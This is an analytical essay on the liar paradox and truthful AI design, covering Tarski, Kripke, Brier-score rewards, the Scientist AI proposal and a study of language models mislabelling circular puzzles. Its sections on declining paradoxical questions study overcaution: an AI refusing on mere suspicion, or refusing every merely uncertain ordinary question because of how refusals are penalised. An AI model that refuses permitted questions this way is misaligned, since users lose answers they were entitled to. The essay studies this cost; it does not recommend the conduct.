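# Does the liar paradox matter for AI systems built to answer truthfully?

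## The liar sentence and the goal of answering truthfully

The liar paradox is the contradiction that follows from applying ordinary assumptions about truth to a sentence such as "This sentence is false." Ancient philosophers discussed it, and medieval logicians such as Buridan studied it at length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), work on it has become an integral part of modern mathematical logic. The paradox is relevant to AI because developers train some systems to give true answers, and it is easy to write a question that has no true answer.

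Suppose a question-answering AI, meaning a system whose only intended output is answers, must reply yes or no and earns a reward only for a true reply. A user asks it:

> Is the correct answer to this question no?

Suppose an AI is asked, "Is the correct answer to this question 'no'?" If it replies "yes", it affirms that the correct answer is "no", so "yes" is not correct. If it replies "no", it denies that the correct answer is "no", so "no" is not correct either. Whoever grades the reply has the same problem, because an answer key that lists "no" makes "yes" the right reply, and vice versa.

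People disagree about how much liar sentences matter for an AI built to answer truthfully. Some think questions about them are rare curiosities that the AI can decline to answer. Others think the same structure appears when an answer changes the thing it describes, when agents predict one another, and when a system judges itself, though none of these cases looks like a riddle. Testing either view requires a little logic, most of it decades old.

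### The contradiction

The assumption about truth behind the paradox looks harmless. The logician Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, illustrated it with snow: the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The general schema is

"S" is true if and only if S,

and Tarski counted a definition of truth as adequate only if every instance of the schema follows from it. Now let L be the sentence "L is not true".

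1. L is either true or not true.
2. Suppose L is true. By the schema, things are as L describes them, so L is not true.
3. Suppose L is not true. That is exactly what L states, so by the schema L is true.
4. Either way, L is both true and not true.

This contradiction is called a semantic paradox because it comes from ordinary assumptions about truth. In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. Similar reasoning about a variant, "Either this sentence is not true or 1 = 0", directly proves that 1 = 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any other claim could replace "1 = 0".

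L uses "not true" instead of "false" because many people first respond that a liar sentence is neither true nor false. That response resolves "this sentence is false" but not L, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, which is what L states. (An AI that tries to decline liar questions runs into a version of this problem.) Banning the phrase "this sentence" would not help much either. In *The Liar*, the philosopher of science John Norton builds a ring of 99 sentences in which each states that the next is false and the last states that the first is false. No sentence in the ring mentions itself, yet there is no consistent way to assign truth values to all of them.

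Tarski traced the contradiction to ordinary logic combined with a language that can name its own sentences, has the word "true" for them, and lets every instance of the schema be asserted. He kept the logic and rejected languages of this kind. His undefinability theorem proves that no language that obeys classical logic and can describe its own sentences contains a predicate that holds of exactly its own true sentences.

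Such a language can still discuss its own grammar and define truth for restricted parts of itself, and a richer language can define truth for all of it. Saul Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, complained that other writers had mistaken Tarski's result for a ban on self-reference, when it is a theorem about what classical languages can express. The consequence for a truthful AI is fairly narrow. If users put their questions in a precise classical language, nobody can write a definition of "true answer" in that same language that covers every question in it, but a definition that covers arithmetic or chemistry is still available. English is not a precise classical language, and Tarski thought the problem of defining truth had only a vague meaning for everyday speech.

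Tarski's paper already contains both of today's attitudes to the paradox. He warned against treating such contradictions as "jokes or sophistries", but a page later he wrote that doing without a self-applied truth predicate does not affect the needs of science "in any essential way".

### No stable answer, several, or one

It helps to write the problem as an equation. Let x be the answer, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let F(x) be the value the statement takes if the answer is x. A stable answer is one for which

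x = F(x).

Mathematicians call such an x a fixed point of F. Here, it is an answer that is still correct after we account for its own effect on the matter. For most statements, F is constant. For example, snow is white whatever anyone answers, so F(x) = 1 for "snow is white" and the only fixed point is 1. Self-reference makes F depend on x, and then three things can happen.

| Sentence | F(x) | Stable answers |
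|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" | 1 − x | none |
| "This sentence is true" | x | 0 and 1 |
| "Either this sentence or its negation is true" | the larger of x and 1 − x | 1 |

The sentence in the middle row is known as the truth-teller. It produces no contradiction, but it can consistently be called either true or false. An AI rewarded for truth therefore has no reason to prefer one answer, and something other than truth has to settle which one it gives. This matters little for a sentence that affects nothing, but it matters more for forecasts that help bring about what they predict, where the equation is the same and each solution corresponds to a different future.

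The last row, which comes from Kripke, shows that circularity alone does not cause the problem. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026), a study of how language models judge circular statements, uses systems of this sort. Each has a unique solution, but nobody can reach it by passing truth values from one statement to the next.

*The Liar and Related Paradoxes* (Vezerides and Kehagias, 2018) gives a general method for turning a collection of sentences about one another into a system of equations, which may have no solution, one, or several. If the first sentence is "the second is true" and the second is "the first is false", their truth values must satisfy x = y and y = 1 − x, which reduce to the liar's equation, x = 1 − x. If each sentence calls the other false, there are two solutions, each with one sentence true and the other false. Norton illustrates this non-paradoxical case with a courtroom in which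 the defence and the prosecution each declare that everything the other side says is false.

Vezerides and Kehagias mainly study truth values between 0 and 1, which give the liar's equation a solution, x = 1/2. They prove that a solution always exists if the functions are continuous, using Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from the space of these truth values to itself has a fixed point. Without continuity, there may be no solution. Consider "the truth value of this sentence is below one half", read as wholly true if its value is below one half and wholly false otherwise. The function for this sentence jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, where a solution would have to lie, so there is none. It is also unclear what a user should do when told that a sentence is half true.

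### Grounded sentences

The number of solutions is one way to sort sentences. Kripke's notion of groundedness is another, and the two do not coincide. Take a pair:

A: "Snow is white."
B: "Sentence A is true."

B is grounded because its truth value can be worked out from A, which is about snow and does not mention truth. The truth-teller and the liar are ungrounded because trying to work out the truth value of either one leads only back to the same sentence.

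Kripke turned this into a construction. It starts with "true" undefined for every sentence and assigns values to the sentences that don't depend on it. Those values settle some uses of "true", which allows more sentences to receive a value, and so on. No later stage changes an earlier value, so the process eventually stops assigning new ones. At that point, called a fixed point, "true" applies to exactly the sentences that come out true. The grounded sentences are those that have a value by then. Kripke also showed that other fixed points give values to more sentences, and that some of them make the truth-teller true while others make it false. No fixed point gives the liar a value, which is how Kripke formally defines a paradoxical sentence.

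The sentence "Either this sentence or its negation is true" is ungrounded too, although the only truth value it can have is true. So an AI that answered only grounded questions would sometimes refuse to answer a question that has exactly one consistent answer.

Whether a sentence is grounded often depends on facts about the world, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to filter questions by their wording. In Kripke's example, Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Nothing is wrong with this sentence, and normally one would check it by counting Nixon's true and false assertions. But suppose Nixon's other assertions about Watergate split evenly between true and false, and the remaining one is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false. Neither speaker needs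 to know this. Kripke concluded that no syntactic or semantic "sieve" can remove the bad sentences and keep the good ones.

Experts also miss such cases. In a story that Kripke repeats, Bertrand Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and Moore said no. Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. If everything else Moore had said was true, the reply was paradoxical, and Russell, an expert on paradoxes, had mistaken it for an ordinary falsehood.

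### What a truth objective rewards

A truth objective is a training or design goal that rewards an AI for true answers, or for probabilities that match what is true. The simplest version gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes its main defect, which is that it encourages confident guessing. A lucky guess gets the same point as an answer the AI knows, while admitting ignorance gets zero, the same as a mistake.

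Their remedy is to make the model also state a probability, and to grade it with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with the outcome. They use the Brier score, which is the squared error (a − q)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an AI gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8. If it rains, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and if it stays dry, the score is 0.64. If the chance of rain really is 0.8, then stating 0.8 gives an average score of 0.16, while stating either 0.6 or 1 gives 0.20. A scoring rule is called proper when, as here, no number gives a better average score than the true probability.

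Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness minus its Brier score. On a set of questions that each require several facts, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when the reward depended only on correctness. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively). *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this combined reward.

This arithmetic needs a value for a. The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* assumes that each possible answer has some probability of being correct, and the liar question has no such probability to match. Training would still run, because someone would write "yes", "no" or "unanswerable" in the answer key and the model would learn to reproduce it. But for this one item, the reward would measure agreement with the key rather than truth. If the key were unpredictable, the safe course would be to state 0.5, which scores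 0.25 whether the key marks the answer right or wrong. The model would have no fact to be uncertain about, even though stating 0.5 looks like honest uncertainty.

Some designs depend more heavily on the assumption. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how probable statements are without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists "a unique correct probability" for any query among the system's intended properties. The paper treats this as a safety feature because a system with only one permissible output cannot choose an answer for its influence on the world. A liar sentence is a direct counterexample if "any query" includes it.

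*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the domain more carefully. The system it describes assigns probabilities only to "valid statements", which describe a property of the world that is either true or false, and a surrounding layer of software can withhold a prediction. This definition excludes the liar sentence, but the system still needs a step that applies it, and the paper gives the requirements for that step without a finished algorithm. Its examples of invalid statements are "Hello!" and "Red is the best color", which are much easier to spot than Jones's remark about Nixon.

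The design can handle a string like "this sentence is false" by recording that somebody uttered it. "A user wrote 'this sentence is false'" is plainly true or false. But the design also calls for a variable that represents whether an asserted claim is itself true, and that variable has no consistent value for a liar sentence unless an earlier step has detected the problem.

### Four questions

The disagreement over whether any of this matters is easier to judge in parts.

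Kripke thought that most ordinary assertions about truth and falsity could become paradoxical, but only if the facts were extremely unfavourable, which suggests that accidental liar sentences are rare. However, the equation x = F(x) can apply to answers that don't use the word "true", so the rarity of liar sentences is weak evidence of how often an AI's answer affects what it describes.

Jones and Moore both show that an AI or its designers cannot always recognize a case of the paradox from the wording alone. It remains an open question whether a system with more information can do better.

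A system that refuses every question containing the word "false" avoids any paradox in Jones's remark, but it can't help anyone check whether the remark is true. The Brier score doesn't cover refusals, so a designer who wants an AI to decline questions must decide how to score a refusal.

In classical logic, the bad cases damage answers to ordinary questions too, because a system that accepted steps 1 to 4 above could prove any statement, including 1 = 0. A person puzzled by the liar sentence can still balance a chequebook. Whether an AI behaves more like the proof system or the person depends on how it is built, and for language models we need experiments to find out.

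## Whether an AI can safely decline paradoxical questions

Many people would first advise an AI faced with the liar sentence to refuse to answer. The argument is that people rarely ask paradoxical questions, that an AI can recognize them, and that nobody needs an answer because none exists. If so, declining does no harm, and designers can treat the liar paradox as a toy problem.

The rarity of paradoxical questions matters to this argument only if an AI sometimes fails to recognize them or loses something by declining to answer. In either case, rarity limits the damage.

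### "Well, so what?"

Ludwig Wittgenstein made an early version of the argument in his 1939 Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics. Alan Turing, who attended, did not accept it. *Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson, 2020) examines the lectures. Wittgenstein described a man who says "I'm lying", from which it follows that he is not lying, from which it follows that he is. "Well, so what?" Wittgenstein asked. He thought the exercise was useless. Nobody uses the sentence to describe anything, he argued, so the contradiction can't conflict with anything, and anyone who fears that it will spread to the rest of language can simply decide to draw no conclusions from it.

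Turing replied with an example in which clerks design a bridge using a logical system that contains an unnoticed contradiction. They follow the rules, get a wrong number in a long calculation, and the bridge falls down. Wittgenstein thought this could happen only if the engineers had a physical law wrong or someone had miscalculated. The philosopher Charles Chihara later objected that Wittgenstein had left out an obvious third possibility, that the clerks calculated correctly with bad rules. Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein by arguing that once the rules forbid inferences from a contradiction, a clerk who makes one has miscalculated, and a thorough enough recheck will find the mistake. *Not a difference of opinion* (2024) offers another reading, in which Wittgenstein never meant to deny that such disasters would occur.

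The defence is fair, but a ban on using contradictions is too weak. Take a relative of the liar that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the name of Curry's paradox, and put a bridge in it:

C: "If C is true, then the bridge is safe."

1. Suppose C is true.
2. Then things are as C states: if C is true, the bridge is safe.
3. Given the supposition, the bridge is safe.
4. So far this shows that if C is true, the bridge is safe.
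5. But that is exactly what C states. So C is true, and the bridge is safe.

The proof contains no contradiction, so a clerk with orders to stop at contradictions would not stop. Logicians have built systems that block the proof by changing the rules for "if" or for "true". An AI that reasons by the ordinary rules must instead notice C and set it aside before reasoning from it.

Wittgenstein granted that contradictions in orders and descriptions can cause trouble, because the person who receives one doesn't know what to do. He said "so what" about sentences that nobody uses.

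### What people ask

The evidence on how rarely people ask paradoxical questions is indirect. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and had a language model sort them by topic. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80%, computer programming 4.2%, and games and role play 0.4%. This suggests that few messages were about the liar paradox, but the paper gives no figure for paradoxical or self-referential questions. A student's question about the liar would presumably count as tutoring, which accounts for about 10% of messages.

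*ShareChat* (2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots chose to make public. It might be a better place to look for paradoxical questions, since people like to share oddities, but for the same reason it would overstate how common such questions are. Its case studies deal with other topics, and there seems to be no published count of paradoxical questions.

Counting how often people ask liar questions might not settle whether an AI can safely decline them. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. If someone checked a random 1.1 million of them and found no liar questions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1.1 million by the usual statistical rule of thumb, or about 49,000 questions a week. Even 49,000 bad answers to riddles would do very little harm. A single paradoxical question on which something important depended would be worse,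 and frequency doesn't measure that risk.

Figures for ordinary users are also weak evidence about people who choose questions to cause trouble. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries outside the scope of their safety argument for Scientist AI. Some questions also come from a component of their design called the Explainer, which proposes further statements for the system to judge, and there is no usage data on those statements.

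Nobody needs to know whether "this sentence is false" is true. But a journalist could have ordinary reasons for wanting to know whether Jones was right to say that most of what Nixon said about Watergate was false.

### Admitting only valid statements

A designer could try to keep paradoxical questions out of the system instead of having it decline them. Bengio and colleagues do this by admitting only valid statements, meaning those that are determinately true or false. A preliminary step, which they call contextualization, turns raw text into such statements, mostly by recording who said what. For example, "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating upward. They leave the algorithm for this step to later work.

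They are more specific about statements concerning the system's own predictions, which they build in levels. The bottom level holds ordinary statements, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." The second level adds statements about the predictions that the system releases for bottom-level statements, for example that the first binary digit of the released probability of rain is 1, meaning the probability is at least one half. The third level adds statements about predictions for second-level statements, and so on without end. Users can also combine existing statements with "and" and "not".

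A statement can therefore mention only predictions for statements from lower levels. Nobody can write "the released probability for this statement is below one half" in the system's notation, because the statement would have to exist before itself. Tarski's answer to the liar paradox is similar, in that each language in his hierarchy has a word for truth in the language below it but none for the truth of its own sentences.

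The levels stop a statement from naming its own prediction, but they don't obviously stop it from *describing* its own prediction. Consider:

> The system will release a probability below one half for the seventh question on Monday's list.

Suppose this is the seventh question on Monday's list. It is plain English about an observable event, and by Tuesday anyone can check it, so it seems to qualify for the bottom level. Yet any number that the system releases will be on the wrong side. If it releases 0.3, the statement is true, and if it releases 0.7, the statement is false. (The design has a separate rule for predictions that affect what they predict, which comes up later.)

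The system's ideal probabilities, those that perfect reasoning from its data would yield, also need levels. Bengio and colleagues count statements about these probabilities as determinate mathematical claims, but a sentence stating that its own ideal probability is below one half leads to a contradiction. If it were true, perfect reasoning would establish this and give it a probability of 1, making it false. If it were false, perfect reasoning would give it a probability of 0, making it true. The published definition adds levels only for released predictions, though extending it to ideal probabilities in the same way looks straightforward.

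Liar sentences can also get in through the variables that represent whether asserted claims are true. Bengio and colleagues have a good reason to require these, since a system without them might learn to predict what people say without ever asking whether they are right. Now let Ann write one sentence on Tuesday:

> The sentence Ann wrote on Tuesday is not true.

The variable v is 1 if Ann's claim is true and 0 if it is not. It must satisfy the liar's equation, v = 1 − v.

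The design describes the world with causal models, sets of equations that fix each variable in terms of others, and every admissible model must have some chance of being correct. A model that contains v = 1 − v cannot be correct, because no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies all of its equations. The definitions therefore exclude the whole model, including everything it gets right about the weather. The remaining models give v some other equation. The system can then state a probability for v, perhaps 0.5, but v no longer represents what Ann wrote, and there is no fact for the probability to match.

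The software around the predictor can withhold a prediction, but the withholding rule that the paper describes in detail wouldn't help here. That rule compares the risk of a specified harm with and without the prediction, and giving a number for Ann's sentence harms nobody, so the sorting step has to catch the sentence.

Ann's sentence is easy to handle because it looks like a liar sentence. The sorter can file it with "Hello!", as words that someone uttered without making a claim about the world, so it doesn't need a truth variable. Bengio and colleagues never discuss the liar paradox, but their definition of a record allows this.

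### When the wording gives no warning

A filter that reads only a sentence's words can't always tell whether the sentence is paradoxical, because that can depend on where it is written. For example, someone might write on a blackboard, "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true." In room 102, this is an ordinary remark about the room next door, but in room 101 it is a liar sentence, which the writer may have produced just by going into the wrong room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the example to the philosopher Charles Parsons.

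Kripke's example of Nixon and Jones shows how much information a better filter would need. Suppose Nixon has made ten assertions about ordinary matters of fact, plus an eleventh that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Jones's only remark is that most of the eleven are false. The eleventh assertion is true if Jones's remark is true and false if it is false, so whether the two statements are paradoxical depends on how many of the other ten are false.

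| False among the ordinary ten | If Jones's remark is true | If Jones's remark is false | Stable verdict on the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 of 11 are false, so it is true | 7 of 11 are false, so it is true | true |
| 5 | 5 of 11 are false, so it is false | 6 of 11 are false, so it is true | none |
| 4 | 4 of 11 are false, so it is false | 5 of 11 are false, so it is false | false |

Only an exact tie produces the paradox. To find out whether there is a tie, an AI has to fact-check everything else Nixon said. The Scientist AI design sorts claims before judging them, so the sorter would need results that the predictor hasn't produced yet.

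Suppose the AI knows nothing about the ten assertions and gives each an independent 50% chance of being false. The chance of an exact tie is then 252 in 1,024, or about 25%, which leaves about a 38% chance that Jones's remark is true and a 38% chance that it is false. A system that must state one probability for "Jones's remark is true" and count the remainder as "false" cannot represent the chance of a tie separately.

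A designer who tried to avoid these problems by putting the words "true" and "false" in levels, as the Scientist AI design does with predictions, might rule out too much. Kripke found this when he considered the idea for human speech. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's White House counsel, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. If "true" and "false" can apply only to statements on lower levels, at least one of these two assertions can't cover the other. Yet people can often work out who is right. If Dean has made even one true statement about Watergate, Nixon's claim about Dean is false. If Nixon's other claims about Watergate are all false as well, Dean's claim about Nixon is true. Politicians and witnesses often accuse each other like this, and an AI that can't represent the accusations isn't much use for checking them.

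Kripke preferred to accept the risk of an occasional paradox. Someone who thinks the liar is a toy problem can fairly reply that an exact tie, combined with Nixon's vouching for Jones, would be very rare. They can add that the result about "sieves" concerns wording and meaning, so an AI with all the facts might still spot every paradoxical case. That seems right, but such an AI would have to do nearly all the work of answering a question before it could decide to decline it.

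### Declining can make the answer yes

Now suppose recognition is perfect, and consider what declining does. A user asks an AI:

> Will you fail to answer yes to this question?

| The AI's reply | What the AI has done | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | answered yes | no |
| no | failed to answer yes | yes |
| declines | failed to answer yes | yes |

The AI would be wrong to answer either "yes" or "no." Declining avoids a falsehood, but the question still has an answer, because the AI's silence makes the answer yes. Anyone watching can truthfully say so, and so can the AI itself a minute later, in reply to a different question. Similarly, nobody can truthfully say "I am not speaking" aloud, although it is true of most people most of the time.

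The AI loses little by declining in this example, because no reply would have earned it a reward for truth and the user learns the answer by seeing it decline. The example does refute the idea that declining puts an AI outside the scope of a question, since people can ask questions about whether the AI will decline.

Declining to answer matters more when something depends on the answer. Bengio and colleagues note that their withholding rule is for settings where withholding is the conservative option, and that settings where it carries its own risks need a separate analysis. One of their examples is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. If the predictor withholds its verdict on a reply, either the reply goes out unchecked or a person in distress gets no reply. The designer has to choose between these, and both carry risks. Any refusal can cause this problem, though,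 and paradoxical questions only add a few more refusals.

Refusals can also carry information. Suppose someone asks whether this sentence is true:

> Either the bridge is unsafe or this sentence is not true.

The sentence "The bridge is unsafe, or this sentence is untrue" is true if the bridge is unsafe, because its first half is correct. If the bridge is safe, its truth depends only on the second half, which makes it a liar sentence. An AI that recognized paradoxes perfectly would therefore answer "true" for an unsafe bridge and decline for a safe one, so its refusal would reveal that the bridge is safe. An AI that declines every sentence that calls itself untrue would decline in both cases. It would then withhold a correct answer when the bridge is unsafe, although the asker could avoid this by asking about the bridge directly.

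### The strengthened liar

If an AI is asked whether it will fail to answer yes, and it declines to answer, an observer can then truthfully say that it failed to answer yes. With the strengthened liar, "this sentence is not true", the observer is no better off than the AI. The sentence isn't about anyone's behaviour, so nothing the AI does can settle whether it is true, and an observer who says that it is not true is only repeating it.

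An AI that declines to judge the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," may still commit itself to that sentence if it explains why it declined. The natural explanation is that the sentence is neither true nor false, which implies that it is not true, and that is what the sentence states. An AI that declines without giving a reason avoids this problem.

Choosing a different label doesn't help. The University of Notre Dame's *The liar paradox*, a set of lecture slides, goes through several candidates, such as "ungrounded", "meaningless" and "not well formed", and constructs a new paradoxical sentence from each. One of them is:

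> This sentence is not true, or it is meaningless.

An AI might be asked whether the sentence "This sentence is either false or meaningless" is true. If the AI calls it meaningless, then the second half is correct, so the sentence is true, but a meaningless sentence can't be true. Philosophers call this the revenge problem. It arises because anyone can put the AI's diagnosis into a new sentence.

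The slides also discuss escaping the paradox by rejecting a sentence without affirming that it is not true, and they give two objections. First, it is unclear what rejecting a sentence means if it doesn't involve claiming that the sentence is not true. Second, a speaker who rejects the sentence for being ungrounded still has the word "ungrounded", which is enough to construct a revenge paradox.

The worry about what rejection means matters little for a computer program. In the Scientist AI design, the software around the predictor can output a marker, "noprediction", in place of a probability. The marker asserts nothing, so it doesn't assert that the sentence is not true.

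Someone could try to take revenge on the marker itself:

> This sentence is not true, or the system withholds its prediction for it.

The result is much milder. If the system withholds its prediction, the second half is a plain fact about what the software did, so the sentence is true and an observer can say so without contradiction. The system has missed one true answer, as it did with the question about failing to answer yes. What a refusal conveys therefore matters. An AI that reports only its own behaviour ("no prediction") will be unable to state the truth of some sentences at the time, whereas classifying the sentence ("this has no truth value") will lead to new contradictions.

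### The price of a refusal

The simplest way to defend declining against these cases is to say that an AI can decline on suspicion. It doesn't have to prove that a question is paradoxical before refusing it, just as a bank doesn't have to prove fraud before blocking a card.

How much an AI loses by declining depends on how likely a paradox must be before it declines. If Kripke is right about how many ordinary assertions are at risk, an AI that declined whenever paradox was *possible* would refuse nearly all fact-checking. It has to decline only when paradox is reasonably likely, so it still has to estimate the facts. In the example where the AI knew nothing about Nixon's ten ordinary assertions, the question has an answer about 75% of the time, and an AI that declined would never give it. Language models also identify paradoxes where there are none, and the next section describes research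 measuring how often.

An AI can often do something better than decline. If a journalist asks whether Jones's remark is true, the AI can report which of Nixon's ten ordinary assertions were false. Whether each assertion was false is a grounded question, and the list contains everything the journalist could have learned from a verdict, whether or not there is a tie. This seems like the strongest point in favour of the toy-problem view, because an AI that refuses to judge the paradoxical sentence can usually still give the person the facts behind it. This approach works less well for a system that must output a single yes, no or probability.

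A defender of declining can also accept that the AI will fail to answer some questions. Every system already fails to answer some out of ignorance, and a few more failures because of paradox would be hard to notice. This is a sensible position for a chatbot. But the designer still has to decide how heavily to penalize refusals in training, and no single penalty would make the AI refuse only the paradoxical questions.

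Under the Brier score, lower is better, and an AI that states 0.5 always scores 0.25. If the penalty for refusing is higher than that, the AI never gains by refusing, and it will state 0.5 for the liar sentence as though it were a coin toss. If the designer lowers the penalty to 0.16, the AI will refuse too often. An AI whose true probability for a claim is p can expect a score of p(1 − p) if it answers honestly, and this exceeds 0.16 whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. It will therefore also refuse every ordinary question on which it is less than 80% sure, because the score does not distinguish questions that have no answer from those that are merely hard.

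An AI could report "no stable answer" instead of giving a bare refusal, so that users can tell a paradoxical question from one that needs more evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe using their predictor as a classifier that returns "True", "False" or "Unknown". "Unknown" would be a poor reply to a question about Ann's sentence, because it suggests that more evidence might help. For Jones's remark, the user should look for more evidence.

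The label is also true of the yes-or-no question "Will you fail to answer yes to this question?", and the AI can give it without answering yes. A student who asks about the liar paradox would learn more from the label than from a refusal.

Revenge is still possible:

> This sentence is not true, or it has no stable answer.

An AI might be asked whether the sentence "This sentence is either false or has no stable answer" is true. If the AI reports that it has no stable answer, then the second half is correct, so the sentence is true and "true" should have been its stable answer. If the AI calls it true, then the first half is wrong, so the second half must be correct and the sentence has no stable answer. If the AI calls it false, then both halves are wrong, but if the first half is wrong, the sentence is true.

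The defender can respond as Tarski did, by restricting the label "no stable answer". The AI would apply it only to questions that don't use that notion, and would refuse the others without labeling them. Software can enforce this automatically in a formal notation with levels. Enforcing it in English is harder, because people can bring the notion in by description, as in "Whatever the AI reports about the seventh question will be wrong", which might itself be the seventh question. Few people will bother to construct such questions, and when they do, a bare refusal is enough, provided the AI can recognize them.

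## How language models handle circular statements

An AI that declines paradoxical questions must tell them apart from questions that only look paradoxical. Some statements refer to one another in a circle and still have a perfectly good solution. Take three speakers:

> A: "What B says is true."
> B: "What C says is false."
> C: "What A says is false, and what B says is true."

The example comes from *Phantom Paradoxes*, in which the researcher Ji Ho Bae tested whether language models mistake such systems for contradictions. Following the references gets nowhere, because A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A and B. But there are only eight ways to assign the truth values, so one can try them all:

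| Assumed values of A, B, C | Values the statements then take |
|---|---|
| true, true, true | true, false, false |
| true, true, false | true, true, false |
| true, false, true | false, false, false |
| true, false, false | false, true, false |
| false, true, true | true, false, true |
| false, true, false | true, true, true |
| false, false, true | false, false, false |
| false, false, false | false, true, false |

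The two columns agree only in the second row, so A and B are true and C is false. A quicker way to see that C is false is that A only repeats B, so the two have the same truth value, and C is true only if they differ.

Someone could easily miss that the statements have a consistent set of truth values. Suppose a person guesses that all three statements are true, looks up the values that follow, and uses those as the next guess. The guesses go to "true, false, false", then "false, true, false", and then back to the start. Every wrong guess in the table ends up in this loop, which resembles the liar sentence flipping between true and false. Bae uses the term "phantom paradox" for the resulting mistake of reporting a contradiction when the statements can be given consistent truth values.

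### The same puzzles without the circle

Bae built 144 circular systems of four, five or six statements and focused on 56 that have exactly one solution. A model was prompted to reason briefly and then label one statement true, false, underdetermined (both values are possible) or inconsistent (no assignment works). Because each of the 56 systems has a solution, "inconsistent" is always the wrong label for them.

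A wrong verdict might only mean that a puzzle was hard, so Bae compared the circular systems with other versions of the same puzzles. One version removes the cycles by replacing some references with the values they have in the solution. In the example above, C's statement could become "false and true". C is then false, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The answers are the same, but a reader can now reach them one step at a time.

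Another version has the same solution but removes any mention of one statement's truth depending on another's. It lists only conditions on the variables, such as "B or C" and "not B or not C", and the solver has to find values that satisfy all of them.

Language models often handle unusual text worse, and the remaining comparison accounts for this. For each model, Bae looked for a version of the puzzle without cycles that was about as predictable to the model, word by word, as the circular one. Renaming the statements was enough to change how predictable a puzzle was without changing its logic.

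The models wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often on the circular systems than on the versions without cycles. The excess was 36.4 points over the lists of conditions and 37.1 points over the controls for predictability. Some replies had no usable final answer, but even if all of those counted against the hypothesis, the first figure would be 30.8. The models differed a lot:

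| Model | Wrong "inconsistent", circular | Wrong "inconsistent", cycles removed | Wrong "inconsistent", conditions only | Correct, circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% |

The number in each name gives the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. Qwen is the smallest and did best by a wide margin. The 11-billion-parameter Llama model labeled even non-circular puzzles inconsistent nearly half the time, and its 11.6-point increase on circular ones could be due to chance.

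The 37.1-point figure adds less than it seems to. In 159 of the 171 cases where Bae found a match, the control was the version without cycles, and in the other 12 neither version was wrongly labeled "inconsistent". The figure is higher than 31.0 because it covers only the matched cases, few of which were Qwen's. Still, unfamiliar text seems a poor explanation, since the circular puzzles were more predictable to all four models than the ones without cycles.

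The comparison with bare conditions also needs some care, because restating the problems that way made the models less inclined to answer "inconsistent" whether or not it was right. Accuracy was 18% on the bare versions, against 32% on the circular ones, and the most common mistake was "underdetermined". When Bae also restated the 36 systems that really have no solution, the share of correct "inconsistent" verdicts fell from 64% to 16%. The comparison does show that the verdict depends on how a problem is presented, because the two versions are logically the same.

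The error also occurs in circular puzzles that don't use the words "true" and "false". Bae also wrote every circular puzzle about registers that are on or off, and the excess over the versions without cycles was 32.1 points, compared with 29.9 for the wording about truth. A filter that searched for the word "true" would therefore miss some of the puzzles that cause the error.

The guess-and-revise loop doesn't seem to be the cause either. In 15 of the 56 systems, repeated revision reaches the solution from any starting guess, yet the models called these inconsistent only slightly less often than the rest (57% against 63% for Gemma). All 56 systems have in common that nobody can settle any value by starting with no values assigned and following references.

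All 56 systems are both circular and, in Kripke's terms, ungrounded, so the main experiment cannot separate the two properties. To separate them, Bae wrote a small set of self-referring English sentences, some grounded and some ungrounded, with the same classical truth values. The ungrounded sentences received "inconsistent" verdicts 23.4 points more often than the grounded ones. But the difference was 37.5 points for sentences that can only be false and 9.4 for sentences that can only be true, and some of the false ones may have looked contradictory for other reasons. The evidence that ungroundedness, rather than circularity, leads to these verdicts comes from 16 families of sentences.

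### Looking for the answer inside the models

A model's internal state tends to differ in a consistent direction between true and false statements. Bae found this direction in each model using 128 simple sums, half of them wrong (such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70"). Bae then measured how far the state leaned toward "true" or "false" at the end of each puzzle's question, before the model wrote any reasoning.

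With the cycles removed, the measurement gave some information about the right answer. Given one puzzle whose answer is "true" and one whose answer is "false", it ranked them correctly 69% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. On the circular puzzles, it did no better than chance (44% to 51%).

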